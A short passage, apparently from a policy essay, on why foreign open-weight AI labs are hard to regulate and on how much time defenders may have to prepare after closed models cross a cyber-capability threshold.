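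Market access and purchasing rules work well against a foreign company that wants European or American customers, and a cloud provider can refuse its business. A laboratory that publishes model weights without selling anything abroad has much less to lose. A court can fine it but may find no assets to seize, and export controls on models don't cover technology it developed itself. Restrictions on the sale of advanced chips can slow its work on the next model, but they can't remove weights it has already published from circulation.

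If an open model from abroad crosses the cyber threshold, defenders can still limit the damage by fixing flaws in advance. AISI estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones. If that gap holds, hospitals, banks and software companies will have roughly that long to prepare between the first closed model crossing a published threshold and anyone being able to download a model with similar abilities. They would need to hear about the crossing immediately, but none of the three state laws requires a company to tell them.
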